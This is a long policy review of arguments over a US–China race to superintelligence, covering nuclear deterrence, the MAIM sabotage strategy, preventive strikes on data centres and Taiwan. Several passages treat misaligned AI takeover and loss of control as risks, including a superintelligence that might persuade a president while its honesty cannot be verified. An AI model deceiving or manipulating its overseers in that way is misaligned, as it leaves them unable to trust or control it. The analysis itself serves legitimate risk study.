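Experts disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 expert survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI is a large existential threat or that it is no threat.

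Racing raises the risk whatever its starting level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as developers know how to control systems more capable than the ones they have built. When tests show that they are about to build a system they do not know how to control, they have to stop. A developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gets little benefit from the tests. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

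Proponents of racing answer that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that AI itself will do much of the safety research. Both points are reasonable, and they show that freezing AI development would hinder safety research. But they don't show that two hostile governments would use their best AI for safety work instead of for getting ahead.

Aschenbrenner replies that a long lead would let America stop when it needed to. But Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive advantage probably requires very sudden progress, since slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Methods for controlling one generation of AI are least likely to work on the next when progress is sudden. A faster takeoff therefore makes a lead more valuable but also makes the leader less likely to stay in control of the AI it has built.

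Solving alignment would not remove the other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that adds up to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, and perfect alignment would lower it only to about 19%. The real risks are not independent, and aligned AI might help with some of the others, but it would not by itself stop a frightened rival from starting a war.

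### If the other side races anyway

The best reply from supporters of racing is that superintelligence would still be built if the United States held back. They argue that American restraint would leave the decision to China, and the world would face most of the same dangers with a dictatorship in charge.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%.

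Small changes in the assumptions would reverse the answer. The 10% covers only loss of control, so if the American project also had a 12% chance of causing a catastrophic war, the total risk would be about 21%. The 20% could also change. If an agreement with inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, holding back would be safer.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what the United States should do if China were certain to race regardless of American actions. They argue that no country faces that situation, because each country's choice affects the other's. An American race would lead China to think it had to race too, while American restraint would leave room for threats, sanctions or an agreement. They also see little sign of an all-out race so far.

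An agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman think even very imperfect inspections could be enough, because in a trust dilemma each country wants to hold back and needs only enough evidence that the other is doing so. They also argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian technology and when the military technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. The first looks doubtful, because AI companies sell the same frontier models that they hope to develop into AGI. A data centre training the next commercial model could therefore look just like one that was breaking the agreement.

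The dispute therefore depends mainly on three premises: that a country racing alone would keep control of its AI and gain dominance, that losing to a rival is worse than the dangers of a two-country race, and that the rival would race regardless of what the first country did. Someone who accepts all three should support racing. Rejecting any one weakens the case for racing, and rejecting the third makes it worth finding out what China would agree to before starting a race.

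Aschenbrenner's claim that racing is also the safer course holds only if the United States can get about two years ahead. Most estimates put its lead at less than 18 months. A six-month delay for safety would use up more than a third of that lead, and by his own reasoning, a government afraid of losing might not pause at all.

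## 2025: Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner's plan would succeed only if a two-year lead were also enough to overcome a country with nuclear weapons. A state that can still destroy its enemy's cities after losing a conventional war does not have to accept its enemy's terms. *Situational Awareness* asserts that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence because better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In 2025, several international security specialists examined this claim closely, and most doubted it.

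### Five problems and one obstacle

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five national security problems that AGI might cause. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented them to a Senate subcommittee the next month:

1. AGI might suddenly give the first country to build it "wonder weapons" and a decisive advantage.
2. It might shift the global balance of power in a broader way.
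3. It might enable people without expert knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction.
4. AI systems might act on their own and threaten global security.
5. AGI, or the race to build it, might make relations between states less stable.

In a June talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that easing one problem could make another worse. For instance, a crash programme to get the wonder weapons first would probably increase instability.

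The first-mover claim depends on the first two problems. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon considers neither likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preventive attack. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous.

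The same reasoning applies to a country that uses AI to outgrow everyone else. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) point out in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that the American economy is already almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's and 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has trouble getting either country to do what it wants. Sam Winter-Levy is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani worked on technology competition with China at the White House. They first published their argument in *Foreign Affairs*.

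Nuclear weapons deter attacks only on what a country values enough to risk its cities for. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore decide an important war without giving the leading state anything close to world domination.

To dominate a nuclear power completely, the leader would have to destroy its weapons before it could use them, shoot them down in flight, or block the order to launch.

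### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Strategists call the destruction of an entire arsenal in one blow a "splendid first strike". It requires finding every weapon. Submarines and mobile launchers are harder to find than missile silos because they move.

Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, though the sound is distorted along the way. Winter-Levy, interviewed with Lalwani on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater.

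AI would have to recognise a submarine from a combination of weak signals: its sound, the slight disturbance its steel hull causes in the magnetic field, and the faint wake that satellite radar might detect on the surface. AI is good at such pattern recognition, but it still needs sensors close enough to pick up a signal. Covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and today's drones can't operate for long or communicate secretly over long distances. Some sensors would have to operate in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

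The defender has cheaper options, such as playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers or keeping its real submarines close to home, where its own forces can protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, America, Russia and China could move theirs to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Lake Qinghai would be a poor hiding place because it is only about 30 metres deep.

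Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide under nets and bridges or in tunnels. AI has more data for finding these trucks, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an AI to recognise them.

An attacker that knows roughly where a missile truck is can bombard the whole area with nuclear weapons. If the truck can drive 20 kilometres in any direction between the last sighting and the explosion, it could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres. If it can drive 30 kilometres, the area grows to about 2,830 square kilometres, and the attacker needs more than twice as many warheads. Driving faster, covering roads with netting and building dummy trucks require little technology, so a country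 could do all three even if its AI were years behind.

### How likely is total success?

Suppose a country has six submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the six searches are independent, the chance of finding them all is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance that at least one escapes. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

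The table gives the chance that at least one target escapes under other assumptions:

| Chance of finding each target | 6 targets | 12 targets | 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 26% | 46% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 6% | 11% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 10% |

The last column could represent a force with many mobile launchers as well as submarines. An attacker that wanted a 99% chance of finding all 100 targets would need a 99.99% chance of finding each one.

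The attacker must also destroy the submarines it finds. If it destroys 95% of them, its chance of eliminating any particular submarine falls to about 90%, and the chance that at least one of six survives rises to 46%. World domination would require disarming more than one country. An American government would have to disarm Russia as well as China.

Real searches would probably not be independent. Submarines of the same class make similar noises and may use the same routes, so a method that works against one may work against the rest. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisier than American ones and partly because they had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic.

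In the extreme case, a new method has a 95% chance of finding all six submarines and a 5% chance of finding none. The chance of finding any particular submarine is still 95%, but the chance that at least one escapes drops from 26% to 5%. Correlation therefore helps the attacker, though a failed attack leaves six submarines able to retaliate instead of one or two. A single countermeasure unknown to the attacker could save the whole fleet.

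The attacker would also struggle to find out whether its real chance of success was 95% or 60%. It could practise following one submarine, but it could not rehearse an attack on every submarine, truck, silo and bomber at once, because the rehearsal might start a war.

Strategists disagree about whether a disarming strike has to destroy every weapon to be worthwhile. Most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless because the remaining 10% would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. If that is right, AI could make American threats more credible even if a disarming strike were not certain to work. But a president who expected to lose two cities would still need an extraordinary reason to attack.

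### Missile defence

An attacker whose first strike failed to destroy all of the other side's missiles might hope to shoot down the rest. A national missile defence would have to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them all in less than 30 minutes. AI could help by predicting the missiles' paths, telling warheads from decoys and designing lighter, cheaper interceptors.

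Aschenbrenner cites the defence of Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped a reported 99% of about 300 Iranian drones and missiles. This example undermines his argument, because the same success rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let three through on average. Even at 99.9%, there would be a 26% chance that at least one got through. Defending one small country against conventional weapons is also much easier than defending the United States against a large nuclear attack.

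His point about robot factories is stronger. Attackers can usually overwhelm missile defences because a decoy costs less than an interceptor, but a country that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile might overcome this. It would still have to build the factories, the interceptors and the radars to guide them, which would probably take years, and its rivals could see much of the construction.

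Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear attack, because those rivals could then switch to weapons it was not designed to stop. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that is supposed to travel thousands of miles. Countries might also smuggle nuclear devices across a border in advance. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields, though a nuclear device would be harder to hide.

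### Interfering with command and control

Command and control systems warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. An AI good enough at hacking might blind the warning satellites or block the order to retaliate. Armed forces are also replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems, which could give hackers more ways in.

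Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten command and control, and the hardest to assess. It requires no new factories or ocean sensors, so a country could attempt it soon after a breakthrough. Defenders will use AI too, and nobody knows which side will benefit more.

Fearon argues that disabling communications would usually be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. The attacker would also need lasting access to some of the best-protected computers in the world. If the other side discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin. Testing malware on the real network would carry the same risk, while a simulated network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real one.

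Hacking cannot reach every part of a nuclear command system. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Governments can disconnect critical computers from outside networks and give senders and receivers printed tables of random codes. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may instruct the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed and nobody is left to give the order. Cutting communications would not necessarily prevent retaliation, and might even help convince the commander to open the letter.

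### What if a superintelligence thinks of something else?

Supporters of the first-mover claim can reply that human analysts cannot predict what a superintelligence might invent. A naval officer in 1900 could not have explained how an enemy might find his ship in fog, because nobody had invented radar. Aschenbrenner expects new kinds of technology and suggests that one of them might deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely.

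Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He says that if a superintelligence might do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it. He adds that racing for such powers would not make sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

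He therefore proposes some limits on what a superintelligence could do. It could not travel faster than light, predict a coin toss that a general makes in private, or be certain whether a war in two years' time would turn nuclear. People with conflicting interests would also have to make thousands of decisions before any weapon it designed was ready for use.

Some of these limits do little to protect nuclear deterrence. Choosing a submarine's course at random makes it hard to predict, but an attacker that can see the submarine does not need to predict its course. Finding submarines is also a different problem from forecasting wars, so limits on forecasting may not apply. Filling the ocean with sensors is physically possible but would be very expensive. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could change the balance. Robots might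 also replace many of the people who slow down production.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further than Fearon and argues that no computer, however powerful, could combine the sensor data well enough for a splendid first strike. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Geist also thinks AI could help the defender deceive its enemy. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his description of AI as a possible "fog of war machine".

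The problem of trusting an untested plan is harder for a superintelligence to solve. Lalwani asks what a president would do if his advisers told him that an AI knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The AI might be right, but the president would have to risk American cities to act on its claim. He would also need to know that the AI was honest, which nobody yet knows how to verify. A superintelligence might be persuasive enough to convince him anyway, but then it would be doubtful that the United States still controlled it.

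The speed of AI progress also complicates the first-mover claim. If AI improves slowly, rivals can anticipate new sensors and interceptors and respond with decoys, faster mobile launchers or more submarines. If it improves within weeks, rivals may have no time to respond, but the leader will also have little time to build new hardware and would have to attack with roughly the satellites and missiles it already had, plus better software.

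Better software could still be dangerous. Winter-Levy points out that if a state suddenly learned much more from intelligence it already collected, its rivals might not notice and would have no reason to change how they hid their weapons. Robots might also build a large military advantage in a year or two, while a rival's bureaucracy was still deciding how to respond. A disarming strike is therefore unlikely but possible, and governments could reduce the danger by strengthening their nuclear forces before a fast takeoff begins.

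### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the slow approach to AGI may be more dangerous than its arrival. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that states miscalculate when they do not know what their rivals can do or how they will react, and that AI makes this uncertainty worse because it is hard to measure. The longer states spend in the "pre-AGI zone", the more chances they have to make a disastrous mistake.

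She also expects AGI to help leaders understand each other. It could simulate, for example, how a rival might react to a blockade or how sanctions might lead to war. Governments and companies could run separate simulations using shared methods, without giving up their secrets. If Washington and Beijing got similar forecasts, each would be less likely to misread the other.

Her argument depends on openness as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can see roughly how much compute their rivals use and how well those rivals' models perform, and she concedes that a state could lose its advantage if it were open and its rival were not. A race for a decisive military advantage gives both sides a strong reason to keep secrets. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter, considers speed dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety.

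Faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also leave less time to repair weaknesses in nuclear forces. A country that needs three years to build new submarines is safer if its rival needs ten years to learn how to find the old ones than if the rival needs only one. Kreps is probably right that openness would help, but the case for speed is much weaker, especially since the two governments would have to agree on the openness first.

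### Fear of a strike that may be impossible

Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that leaders' expectations about AGI will matter more for deterrence than how close it really is. A government that wrongly thinks its missiles will soon be useless has the same reason to act as one that is right.

Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch. If Chinese leaders thought American AI might find their launchers within hours, they would have less reason to wait to see whether a warning was false. American leaders who knew this would have more reason to fear an early Chinese launch.

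Precautions that protect a nuclear arsenal can also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect frightened states to build more warheads, drive their mobile launchers faster and let crews fire without waiting for orders that an enemy might intercept or block. They worry especially about states with less money and less experience managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

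Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, applies similar reasoning to nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he argues that beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk states will take when they integrate AI into their nuclear systems. A state that trusts its ability to retaliate can keep unreliable AI out of these systems, but one that fears losing that ability may adopt AI before it is safe, or try to stop its rival's AI project before the supposed threat becomes real.

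## 2025: Sabotage and preventive attack against a rival's AI projects

A country that fears a rival's superintelligence could attack the project building it rather than the rival's missiles. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a strategy around this possibility. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, opposes an American Manhattan Project for AGI because China and Russia would probably not let it finish.

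They argue that a bid for an AI monopoly threatens other countries whether it succeeds or fails, because a state could use a superintelligence to dominate its rivals or lose control of it and endanger everybody. Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that its superintelligence was for peaceful purposes.

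### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to wreck any such project. The threatened responses form a ladder:

1. Rivals spy on the project.
2. They sabotage it secretly, for instance by spoiling a training run.
3. They attack it openly through computer networks.
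4. They strike the data centres with conventional weapons.
5. They threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting low gives the other government a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone, rather than in retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to last only some years, until governments can check on each other more reliably.

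The strategy has two other parts. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Competitiveness means making more AI chips and drones in the United States and using AI widely in the economy and the armed forces. Both countries would therefore keep developing AI, but neither would try to leave the other helpless.

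The idea of bombing data centres predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes as a way to enforce an agreement, but MAIM could begin without one.

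*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes the claim that states will sabotage each other's AI projects anyway from the claim that governments should try to make this standoff stable. Critics of MAIM often conflate the two, but a person could easily accept the first and doubt that stability is possible. Stability requires that rivals can detect a dangerous project, agree on what makes it dangerous, disable it in time and keep the fighting limited.

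### Seeing the project and drawing a line

Frontier AI is currently fairly easy to find. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that developers might learn to train models across many scattered sites, or a government might pay for underground ones. A spy who finds a data centre must still learn what the AI inside can do. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, worry that a government with poor intelligence about its rival would attack too early.

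Hendrycks's preferred red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis thinks this line comes far too late. If the recursion led to superintelligence within weeks, a rival would have to notice it, believe it and respond almost immediately. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months or years. Ord's point that training runs take months supports them, but a foreign government could lose much of that time arguing over what its spies had found.

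A rival could also approach the line in small steps, which strategists call salami slicing. AI does a growing share of AI research, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a feedback loop may already be visible in coding agents. A government that has tolerated AI doing 60% of the work will find it hard to justify bombing a data centre because the share has reached 65%. Developers cannot help much with this, since they often fail to predict what their next model will be able to do, and people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after training.

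Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. The example is weaker than it looks, because a government that shuts down a power grid knows it is attacking, while a company could start a recursion without its own government realising how far it had gone.

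More openness would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state cannot punish a violation it needs the inspections to detect. It could threaten something else the rival values, but that would be a dangerous kind of blackmail. He would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or assembling very large data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily, but such a line would also delay much useful AI.

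### Stopping the project

MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which persuades a country that its plan will fail, rather than deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that it will regret succeeding. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could block enough of a rival's progress. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if one goes wrong. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis expects missiles and drones to have similar trouble reaching enough of the hardware, and an attacker might hesitate to use them openly.

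In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other, which slowed both down, but he has not yet seen any kind of attack stop AI development. He admits the sample is small. The players were also not governments that believed their survival was at stake.

Rehman and colleagues make the more basic objection that a government that defies the threat of sabotage loses, at worst, the superintelligence project it would have given up by obeying. If sabotage works 90% of the time, defiance still gives a 10% chance of dominance, though the government must spend money on the project, while obeying gives no chance. Denial alone therefore does little to deter a government that wants dominance badly and can tolerate failure. Deterring it requires something else, such as the danger of war or the prospect that the rival will stop too.

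Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to deter, because a state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to stop its AI project would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it gives up much of the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which would have failed if it had only delayed a nuclear war.

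Even a delay could matter if the race were close. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by eight, the follower takes the lead by two months and becomes the next target. But Wildeford and Delaney question whether rivals would have a reason to attack. They put China only about six months behind in 2025 and think it could probably steal an American model. A commenter defending the MAIM paper beneath their article agrees that the incentive to attack depends on the gap in capability. The commenter counts stealing a model as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows that gap, which would make ordinary espionage the mildest form of MAIM.

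### Keeping retaliation limited

A country that threatens sabotage can be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney cite America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might accept the risk of an American superintelligence in a few years to avoid risking nuclear war now. The United States could also promise massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) without clear rules.

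Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it is self-defence, because the bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and they expect other governments to agree once those governments understand superintelligence. But the target's view is what matters in a crisis. As long as most people regard training a model as ordinary business, an American president would have trouble treating a missile strike on a data centre as anything but an attack on the country.

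These strategists disagree most sharply about protecting data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that both countries keep their projects vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to limit missile defences. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient, inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. A rival has less reason to attack an industry that would recover quickly.

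Strong defences protect a bid for dominance just as well as they protect ordinary AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing but warn that if AI projects became secure against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain. The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* makes this more likely, since guards and software that stop a terrorist from stealing a model also hinder a foreign intelligence service.

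Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that both countries show restraint, reassure each other and become more resilient, without threatening preventive war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a regime of threatened sabotage would probably be safer than an international arms race, but that countries could still build misaligned AI under it. A government might rush to finish before its rivals were ready to strike. The Lowy Institute expects winner-takes-all competition to reward whoever launches an unfinished, unsafe AGI first.

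### When would a state attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND conclude that the probability of a preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's.

The decision to attack depends on how leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. According to a later version quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), the danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be sudden and whoever is first to keep a lasting advantage.

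A simple calculation shows how these judgements interact. Attacking looks worthwhile if

p × L × q > w × W,

where p is the chance that the rival will otherwise gain dominance, L is the loss if it does, q is the chance that the attack prevents this, w is the chance that the attack starts a major war, and W is the cost of that war. Let domination by the rival cost 100 and a nuclear war cost 300. The other numbers are equally invented:

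| Leader and method | p | q | Loss prevented | w | Expected cost of war | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful leader, missile strike | 20% | 50% | 10 | 10% | 30 | No |
| Convinced leader, missile strike | 80% | 50% | 40 | 10% | 30 | Yes |
| Convinced leader, missile strike on dispersed and hardened sites | 80% | 20% | 16 | 10% | 30 | No |
| Doubtful leader, covert sabotage | 20% | 20% | 4 | 1% | 3 | Yes, barely |

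The first two leaders have the same rival and the same weapons, and differ only in what they believe about AGI. The missile strike begins to look worthwhile when p passes 60%. Clark warns that people who advise governments may push leaders to attack by convincing them that AGI will be decisive. The third row shows why Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading out and hardening data centres. The last row suggests that covert sabotage is much likelier than bombing, even by governments that doubt the idea of superintelligence.

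The calculation leaves out any war that would happen anyway. If the doubtful leader expects an 8% chance of the same war later without an attack, a missile strike adds only two percentage points of risk. That is an expected loss of 6, less than the 10 the strike prevents, so the strike looks worthwhile. Von Neumann's case for bombing the Soviet Union had the same form. The calculation also counts an attack as a success only if it prevents dominance permanently. An attack that gains six months has a much lower q unless the attacker can use the time to catch up or reach an agreement.

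It also suggests why a state with an AGI monopoly might be the more dangerous one. Its leaders would have seen what AGI can do, so they would have fewer doubts about what a rival could do with it. Their own AGI might also make an attack more likely to succeed and retaliation less likely. The danger of war would therefore remain even if the United States reached AGI first, and it could become the attacker.

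Countries other than China might also feel threatened by an American project. IAPS suggests that Russia has more reason to attack because, unlike China, it has little hope of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point, adding that a country in this position might prefer outright war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

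States have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons many times:

| Year | State considering attack | Target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | United States | China | No | Washington decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb that October |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | A few | Moscow asked how Washington would react to a strike, but did not carry one out |
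| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | No | Israel bombed a reactor, and Iraq started a larger secret programme |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Perhaps one or two | Washington negotiated instead, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | No | Israel bombed a reactor, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it |
| 2025 | Israel and United States | Iran | No | They bombed several nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base |

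In every case where a state attacked, the target had no nuclear weapons. In 1969, the Soviet Union refrained from attacking China, whose nuclear arsenal was tiny compared with its own. Fear of nuclear retaliation was not always the reason for restraint, since North Korea could have killed huge numbers of South Koreans with conventional artillery in 1994. Six cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that governments usually attack when they expect to survive the response comfortably.

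Neither the United States nor China could expect the other to accept a strike on its data centres without retaliating. A conventional missile heading for a data centre might look like the start of a nuclear attack, and even if it did not, the target's leaders would not know what was coming next. Data centres also differ from the reactors bombed in Iraq and Syria. Each reactor was a single building central to a weapons programme, while a country's AI industry has many sites and serves millions of ordinary customers.

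In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. In a report published that August by CNAS (2026), Jacob Stokes wrote that in an extreme case the American government should consider striking the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before the AGI was finished. He added that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI hazards, records that many people criticised the proposal as reckless. The entry omits the proposal's conditions, and a worried official in Beijing might overlook them too.

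### Taiwan

China could interfere with American AI without attacking American territory. TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight to defend Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja say a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would be the most obvious way to do this.

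Export controls have reduced the harm this option would do to China. The fewer advanced chips its AI companies can buy from TSMC, the less they lose if the factories stop. But the rest of China's economy still depends heavily on Taiwanese chips and foreign trade, and a blockade would disrupt both.

The effect on American AI would also be gradual, because chips already in data centres would keep working. If the American stock of compute normally doubles every year, a year without new chips would leave the United States with half the compute it would otherwise have had, and two years would leave it with a quarter. With the threefold yearly gain from better software assumed earlier, these losses amount to delays of about eight and fifteen months. An eight-month delay would cancel a six-month lead, but that gain is small compared with the harm of a war between nuclear powers.

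The greater danger with Taiwan is that a dispute over the island could merge with one over AI. China might blockade Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and Washington might still see the blockade as an attempt to cripple American AI companies. Beijing might see American forces sent to protect Taiwan as protecting an American bid for dominance. Each government would then have two reasons to fight, and a concession on one might not resolve the other.

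*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making more AI chips in the United States partly because of this danger. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. As production there grows, a blockade of Taiwan would do less harm to American AI, but the United States might also have less reason to defend the island. If the Chinese government wanted to use the chip factories as leverage, it would do better to act while most of them were still in Taiwan.

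## 2025: What China is aiming for, and whether adoption matters more than invention

People who argue that America should race to AGI assume that China is racing too, or soon will be. Chinese leaders have said for years that they want to lead the world in AI, but that could mean building the most capable systems or getting the most use out of systems that other countries can also build. The Chinese government talks mostly about use, though some of China's best AI companies talk about AGI.

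### What Chinese leaders say

The Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party, regularly meets to hear a lecture by an expert on one subject and a speech about it by Xi Jinping. On 25 April 2025 the subject was AI, for the first time since 2018. ChinaTalk recommends reading the official summary closely because Xi rarely speaks about AI.

According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wanted China to "win superiority" in AI. He called for breakthroughs in basic theory and for China to make its own high-end chips and software, but also wanted AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications". He warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology and respond to emergencies. The summary does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

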